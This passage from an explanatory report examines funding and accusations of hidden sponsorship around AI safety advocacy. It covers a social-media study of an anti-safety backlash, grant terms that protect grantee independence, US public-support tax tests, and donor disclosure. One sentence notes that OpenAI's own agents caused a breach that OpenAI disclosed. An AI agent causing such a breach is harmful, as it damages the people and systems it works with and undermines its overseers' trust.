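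Wang also points out that Anthropic ranks second among contributors to Lieu's campaign and first among contributors to Obernolte's. American companies can't give directly to candidates for Congress, so these rankings count donations from their employees and political committees. The rankings may show that Anthropic's staff like both men, but they don't show a connection between either man's bill and the letter, which came out five days after the bills.

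The word "premeditated" is partly fair. A week is a short time to collect 1,300 signatures from competing companies, so the organizers may well have already had a draft or a list of contacts. But effective altruists did not need to plan the breach, because OpenAI's own agents caused it and OpenAI disclosed it. Campaigners often prepare for an event that will make people listen, and PauseAI openly tells donors that this is its strategy.

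The links were also easy to find. Wang found Encode's supporters on Encode's own website, and the phrase about "organizational support" seems to be the letter's own acknowledgment. People with ties to effective altruism helped organize "Pacing the Frontier," but Wang has no evidence that a donor asked for the letter or chose its demand, and the signers' salaries came from the companies they wanted to slow down.

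### Ten thousand tweets

Tyler Johnston, whose Midas Project had received one of OpenAI's subpoenas, investigated the people making these accusations in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026). Using AI tools, he searched X for keywords, collected more than 10,000 posts from the weeks around the resignation, and identified dozens of accounts that had promoted the backlash. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult," linking AI safety to the "woke left," and criticizing METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He then counted each day's posts to see when each argument became popular and which accounts repeated it most.

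Each line of attack had been around for some time but became much more frequent immediately after Coxon resigned. Johnston concludes that the backlash came in large part from an overlapping set of accounts tied to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House. He names Leading the Future and its backer Andreessen Horowitz; Innovation Council Action, which Jordan Schachtel of The Dossier advises; and Alliance for the Future, which opposes regulation and does not disclose its donors.

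Johnston also reports evidence that industry control doesn't fully explain the criticism. Some of the busiest critics had no known ties to the industry, including the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams. A few were on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who dismisses fears about AI safety as industry hype. Johnston describes other accounts' links to the industry as uncertain.

The study is better at showing who took part than whether anyone coordinated them. Johnston searched for posts that made these attacks, so he could find the loudest critics but couldn't measure their share of all the skepticism about Coxon. Many people independently reacting to the biggest AI story of the year would also produce a jump after September 8. Johnston's timing argument has the same weakness as Thayer's, since people on the same side of a dispute tend to post about the same news at the same time. A similar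 count of posts praising Coxon would probably have found many accounts linked to Coefficient Giving.

Johnston's count does establish that many of the people complaining about funding from interested parties had such funding themselves. He says the charge of a paid influence campaign fits "the accusers just as much as it fits their targets," and accepts that well-funded safety groups deserve skepticism too. Model Republic found better evidence of coordination in November, when it traced the tracking links in paid influencers' posts.

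Both sides were too quick to infer insincerity from funding. Thayer treated Moskovitz's and Tallinn's investments as a reason to distrust a warning about the company they had invested in. Some readers of Johnston's study will treat Andreessen Horowitz's money as a reason to ignore anything its allies write about effective altruism. But an investor who thinks regulation would be a disaster will fund campaigns against it as well as argue against it, and a donor who fears extinction will fund people who warn about it. A funding record shows who has an interest in the argument, and readers still have to judge the argument itself.

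### How the accused have answered

People accused of having hidden backers have denied it, disclosed their funding, accused their critics in return, or said nothing. These are some of their answers and what followed:

| Accused | Charge | Answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aileen Getty | Oil money was secretly behind the soup protest | Disclosed her funding and defended the protest | The rumor no longer needed a secret sponsor, but critics could still call her a hypocrite |
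| Encode | Musk was paying it to attack OpenAI | Denied it and publicized the subpoena | An OpenAI executive publicly expressed unease about the subpoenas |
| Humans First | It was a front for Moskovitz | Denied it and said its critics took AI companies' money | The accusations continued, some of them now about Democrats and Greens |
| OpenAI | It hid its role in the child-safety coalition | Did not answer Gizmodo's questions | The coalition lost two members, but a child-safety law that OpenAI supported still passed |
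| Leading the Future | Its money reached the fake news site Acutus | Admitted that a vendor had used the site and dismissed the vendor | Journalists kept investigating its network |
| Coxon | Effective altruists organized his resignation | Denied working with outside organizations and pointed to the shares he gave up | Pirate Wires contradicted the denial |

These outcomes don't show which answer works best. Encode would have won sympathy whatever it said, because it was a small nonprofit facing a sheriff's deputy. The two members left OpenAI's coalition because they learned who was funding it, so a prompt answer to Gizmodo would not have kept them. The experiments on hidden sponsors don't help much either, because none of them let the accused group reply.

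The cases suggest that a narrow denial is safer than a broad one. Encode denied receiving money from Musk or speaking to him, and OpenAI's Jason Kwon responded with suspicions but didn't identify a payment. Coxon's denial covered every outside organization, so one publicist's involvement was enough to contradict it. He could have said that DEY. was handling his interviews and that he had written the posts himself, if both were true, which would have left Pirate Wires much less to reveal.

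Accusing the critics in return can reveal something the public should know, but it does not answer the original question. Even if everything in Johnston's study is right, Coxon could still have had an undisclosed publicist. Amy Kremer of Humans First was in a similar position when she attacked her critics' funding, because her own group had not repaid its loan from the Center for AI Safety.

Johnston thinks the backlash is "in many ways" working. As evidence, he notes that the White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism," and that Donald Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX." But Trump's AI adviser had blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" almost a year earlier, so the accusations against Coxon may only have given the administration another chance to repeat a view it already held.

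The early evidence on the public points the other way. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research polling suggesting that AI grew more in importance to the public in a week than in the past year. But the polling measures attention, and people could have been paying attention because they believed Coxon or because they were angry at him. His posts had 173 million views by September 25, about two-thirds of them by the end of September 9. Most of that audience probably saw the warning before any accusation, so the affair is a poor test of how to answer an accusation.

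## How a large grant can be structured to protect a group's independence

Jacob Coxon had to answer questions about his backers after millions of people had read his warning. A group considering a large grant can settle most such questions beforehand, because it and the donor still have to agree on what the money is for, how long it will last and who can cut it off. The evidence about which terms work comes mostly from single cases, several outside AI safety, but US tax law allows some exact calculations.

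### What the money is for

General support is money that a group may spend on anything within its mission. A restricted grant pays for a named project or forbids certain uses. The Garland Fund's money for the NAACP ended up paying only for school lawsuits. General support would have let the NAACP choose differently. But a donor who decides every year whether to renew general support still has influence, because the group's leaders have a reason to guess what the donor likes.

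Restrictions can also protect the donor. Early in 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that the company had forbidden the group to use the money in federal races, though many people had expected it to buy advertisements for sympathetic candidates in the midterms. Anthropic gave again in July, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* quotes it as extending the ban to state and local elections for both gifts. This is philanthropic channeling by contract, since Anthropic paid for public education and excluded election spending, the tactic Leading the Future was using on the other side. The ban may have less effect than it seems to, because a group with plenty of money for education can spend its other income on elections.

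In February 2026, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, told CNN that the company was not yet giving to political action committees or 501(c)(4)s because it wanted to keep control of its political spending, as Gold reports in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*. A donor to an independent group does give up that control. A month earlier, OpenAI's lawyers had created the child-safety committee, which let the company keep control of its spending.

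### How long the money lasts

A three-year grant lets a group hire people and, in the second year, take a position the donor dislikes, provided the donor can't stop paying. Donors don't always pay what they promise; the Garland Fund gave the NAACP less than a third of what it had pledged. Coefficient Giving makes long commitments in global health, including $4.5 billion over three years to charities recommended by the research group GiveWell (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). But a protest group is much more likely to embarrass its donor than a charity that hands out mosquito nets.

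A grantee can speak more freely with money in the bank than with money that a donor has only promised. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended a grant to the researcher John Wentworth in September 2026. On October 3, SFF announced that its donors would not pay the remainder, because of public statements by Wentworth that it found objectionable. SFF had already paid an earlier grant.

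The organization that runs SFF's grant rounds also does not want to fund work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse." A protest group could reasonably wonder whether a rude placard outside OpenAI's offices would count. The group would be safer with an agreement that lists the few reasons a donor may stop paying, such as fraud or support for violence.

A donor can also give the whole grant at once. In 2021 the programmer Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) what FLI's *Finances* calls a "large and unconditional donation." FLI did only limited fundraising in 2025 and covered its shortfall from funds it treats as an endowment. Having this money makes it easier for FLI to support PauseAI, which more cautious funders avoided. But leaders with an endowment also don't need to persuade members or small donors, so independence from the donor doesn't make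 them accountable to anyone else.

### One donor, several donors or a fund

GiveWell limits its dependence on Coefficient Giving, which began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures may pay for no more than 20 percent of GiveWell's operating expenses, according to GiveWell (2017). The same cap would greatly restrict a small group's funding. A group that raised $600,000 from other donors over five years could accept only $150,000 from its main donor in that time. A cap that starts high and falls each year would be more realistic.

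Having several funders protects a group's independence less if the same people supply the money. Moskovitz and Tuna's grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, expects to allocate about $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026. SFF had always distributed Jaan Tallinn's money, but Manifund reports that Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million in SFF's main 2026 round. Both men also back Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses a similar process. A group could therefore list three funders and still get most of its money from Moskovitz and Tallinn.

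A pooled fund puts its own staff between the donors and the groups. The Astralis Foundation, for example, combines money from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates. One donor can't easily punish a grantee for a protest, and the grantee doesn't know which donor to please, but it now has to please the fund's staff. SFF's operator has asked a panel of nine organizations, including CAIS, for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants, so established organizations may help judge newcomers that compete with them for money and attention. A fund also makes money harder to trace, because a grantee that names the fund may not name the people who paid into it.

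Participatory grantmaking lets a community, rather than a donor or professional staff, decide who gets funded. PauseAI US tried to raise money this way in the Donation Election, a vote among users of the effective altruism movement's main forum. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, the group's leader, Holly Elmore, argued that many charitable funders exclude political organizations, so a small gift would matter more to PauseAI US than to an established animal welfare fund. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore recalls that she spent "tons of time" on demanding questions and did well in the rankings, but didn't win the money. Some readers of the discussion donated separately.

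The vote spread the decision among many people, but they were effective altruists, not the wider public that PauseAI US hopes to organize. It also favored people who had time to argue on a forum. To give a group's members more power, a donor could let them divide a fixed sum among local chapters.

### How US tax law measures dependence

A 501(c)(3) is either a public charity or a private foundation, and an advocacy group normally wants to be a public charity. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025), it can qualify by getting at least one-third of its support over five years from governments, the general public and other public charities. A private donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2 percent of the group's total support over those five years, and the IRS treats spouses, certain relatives and the entities they control as a single donor.

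Suppose a group raises $3.0 million in five years, $2.4 million of it from one private donor. The remaining $600,000 comes from people who each gave $60,000 or less. Two percent of $3.0 million is $60,000, so only that much of the large donor's money counts. Public support is therefore $660,000, or 22 percent of the total, and the group fails the one-third test. Raising the same $3.0 million in other ways would change the result:

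| Source of the $3.0 million | Public support | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $2.4 million from one private donor, $600,000 in small gifts | $660,000 | 22% |
| $2.4 million split equally among four unrelated donors, $600,000 in small gifts | $840,000 | 28% |
| $2.4 million split equally among seven unrelated donors, $600,000 in small gifts | $1,020,000 | 34% |
| $2.0 million from one donor who matches $1.0 million in small gifts two to one | $1,060,000 | 35% |
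| $2.4 million from a publicly supported charity, $600,000 in small gifts | $3,000,000 | 100% |

The matching grant is the most useful of these for a group with one rich supporter. If the donor gives two dollars for every dollar from small donors, the group passes the public support test. At three to one, its public support would be only 27 percent. Matching also rewards the group for finding supporters, who can replace some of the donor's money later. Small gifts also have political value. The Secure AI Project, a policy group, wanted individual donors at any amount because they would show a broader base of support, according to Eevee (2025), in *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*. But a group with poor supporters gets a smaller match than one whose members are software engineers.

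The last row shows that a group can score 100 percent on the test while still depending on a single funder. The IRS does not apply the 2 percent cap to gifts from publicly supported charities, so the same $2.4 million raises the group's score from 22 to 100 percent if it comes from such a charity. The cap still applies, though, if a donor gives the money to a charity and earmarks it for the group.

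A group with 22 percent public support may still qualify as a public charity. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* explains that an organization with between 10 percent and one-third public support can keep that status if its "facts and circumstances" show that the public supports it. The group has to keep trying to raise money from the public. The IRS also considers whether its board represents the public's broad interests and, if it has members, whether ordinary people can afford the dues. A protest group with a rich patron could keep its status partly by recruiting paying members.

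The IRS also lets a group leave an "unusual grant" out of the calculation. The grant must come from a disinterested person, be attracted by the group's public support, be unexpectedly large, and otherwise endanger the group's status. A surprise bequest fits this description much better than yearly gifts from a founder.

A new 501(c)(3) doesn't need to pass a public support test until its sixth tax year, so it has time to prepare. A group that fails every available test becomes a private foundation. The Tax Adviser's *Public support for not for profits* warns that this can put donors off and bring stricter, more expensive rules. Private foundations also pay heavy taxes on money they spend on lobbying, which would be a serious problem for a group that exists to influence Congress.

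These rules cover PauseAI US, a 501(c)(3), but not PauseAI, whose central organization is a Dutch foundation. They don't cover 501(c)(4)s either, so a single donor can fund one indefinitely, though without a tax deduction. Federal law limits the deduction's value to 35 cents per dollar for the richest Americans, so giving $1 million to a 501(c)(3) costs them about as much as giving $650,000 to a 501(c)(4).

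### When the donor leaves

The group in the example raises an average of $600,000 a year, $480,000 of it from the large donor. If that donor stops giving, the group has $120,000 a year. At $100,000 per employee, it can afford only one of its six employees, who has to run the office, look after the volunteers and find new money. The group also still has to pay its lease. PauseAI UK was close to this position when it reported having about three months of money left at minimal spending, and about £13,000 in gifts from individuals over the previous two months.

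The group's tax position would recover slowly because the old gifts stay in the five-year calculation. If other income remained at $120,000 a year, public support would rise to 26 percent in the first year after the donor left and 31 percent in the second. The group would not pass the one-third test until the third year, and it might have closed by then.

A final grant can turn the collapse into a gradual decline. Suppose the donor gives one more year's money, $480,000, but spreads it over three years, and the group increases its other income by 25 percent a year:

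| Year | Other income | Final grant | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150,000 | $240,000 | $390,000 |
| 2 | $188,000 | $160,000 | $348,000 |
| 3 | $234,000 | $80,000 | $314,000 |
| 4 | $293,000 | None | $293,000 |

The group ends up with about half of its original budget instead of a fifth. This result depends on the assumed growth rate, which is optimistic for a group that has never needed to raise much money. Without growth, the grant would only postpone the layoffs, so it would make sense to spend part of the first year's money on a fundraiser. It would also make sense for the donor to promise the final grant at the start, because a donor who decides on it only when leaving can withhold it from a group that has caused trouble.

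### Donors who own shares in the laboratories

Much of the new money for AI safety will probably come from people whose wealth is equity in AI companies. Anthropic has committed 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Anthropic's public benefit fund and how it compares* (2026). Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity, as KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports. Some of this money could reach groups that protest outside Anthropic's offices.

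A person with $100 million of Anthropic shares loses $10 million if a new law cuts their value by a tenth. If this person pays a group to campaign for the law anyway, the gift is good evidence of sincerity. But the same potential loss gives shareholders a reason to prefer harmless groups, or ones that direct their anger at OpenAI. Another problem, Stan points out, is that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. A successful campaign for a pause could shrink the fortunes that paid for it. A group that receives shares can protect its reserves by selling them immediately, but this doesn't protect next year's gift from a fall in the share price.

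The argument for accepting such money is that few other people with large fortunes care about AI risk, and that industry groups will take money from their own backers. Employees of AI companies may also be among the best-informed critics. PauseAI UK accepts such money under conditions. Anyone who gives more than £10,000 must tell the group where the money came from, whether they are acting for someone else and whether they have major financial interests in AI, not counting index funds. The board then decides whether to accept the gift. It will usually take money from someone with AI shares, but only without restrictions, and it promises to return the gift if the donor tries to influence its strategy.

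PauseAI UK lets donors stay anonymous to the public but not to its board. It would prefer to publish every gift, but much of the money available to it comes only if the donor stays publicly anonymous. Some donors work for AI companies and fear retaliation. Others fund think tanks that don't want to be associated with protesters. The board's check makes it harder for a hidden sponsor to set the group's demands, but outsiders have to trust the board, which includes the director, whose salary depends on the gifts.

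The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, governments, and political parties active in AI policy. This rule is easy to explain and leaves critics little questionable funding to find. Astralis can do without this money because it has other wealthy donors, and it expects to move about $100 million in 2026. PauseAI UK has only a few months of funding and would lose a large part of its possible income if it adopted the same rule. The rule is also rather blunt, since it excludes £50 from a junior employee but allows £5 million from an outside investor.

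A group could cap the share of its budget that comes from AI wealth, as GiveWell caps its main donor's share. The group could then survive a falling-out with those donors, though it would need enough other income for the capped share to be a useful sum. A group could also accept a single donation instead of an ongoing membership. The Blender Foundation, which develops free 3D software, did this after its community objected to Anthropic joining its development fund as a member, according to the foundation's *Upcoming Blender Development Fund and AI Policies*. This left Anthropic with no membership to renew or cancel. The foundation apologized for not consulting contributors earlier, which suggests that they objected partly to how it had made the decision.

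Donors can remove some of the conflict of interest themselves. Coefficient Giving also invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. In October 2026 it announced that by default it and Good Ventures would donate the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that their funding of AI policy does not depend on the value of companies the policy would affect. The charity confirmed the arrangement in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). A malaria charity is a sensible recipient because it has no influence over AI law. The commitment covers the two organizations' investments, but not every share that a donor behind them might own personally.

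### What the law makes groups disclose

US law requires surprisingly little public disclosure of who funds advocacy. The basic rules for large donors differ by legal form:

| Type of group | Does the IRS receive donors' names? | Does the public? |
|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Yes | No |
| 501(c)(3) private foundation | Yes | Yes |
| 501(c)(4) | No, only the amounts | No, except for some donors who pay for election advertising |

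The group in the example could therefore keep the name of its $2.4 million donor private as a public charity, but would have to disclose it publicly if it failed the public support test and became a private foundation. Reporters can sometimes trace a grant from a private foundation, because the foundation has to publish a list of its grants. They have much more trouble tracing an individual's donation to a 501(c)(4).

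Some organizations disclose more than they must. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists every gift of $70,000 or more to the research group, with the date, the amount and, for some grants, the project. The listed gifts from Coefficient Giving since 2022 add up to almost $48 million. FLI publishes its latest US tax return and lists its funding sources in the European Union's lobbying register. Full Fact's *Donation refusal policy* commits the British fact-checking charity to telling its regulator about any anonymous gift of £25,000 or more. This arrangement could suit donors who fear retaliation. But because of its political work, PauseAI UK isn't a registered charity, so it would need to find another outsider to check such gifts.

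The public can't tell from a list of gifts who makes a group's decisions, as the Garland Fund's openly announced grant shows. Groups could publish their grant agreements as well, including any restrictions on tactics, any board seats for the donor and the conditions under which the donor may stop paying. If a donor insists on anonymity, the group could remove the donor's name and still publish the terms.
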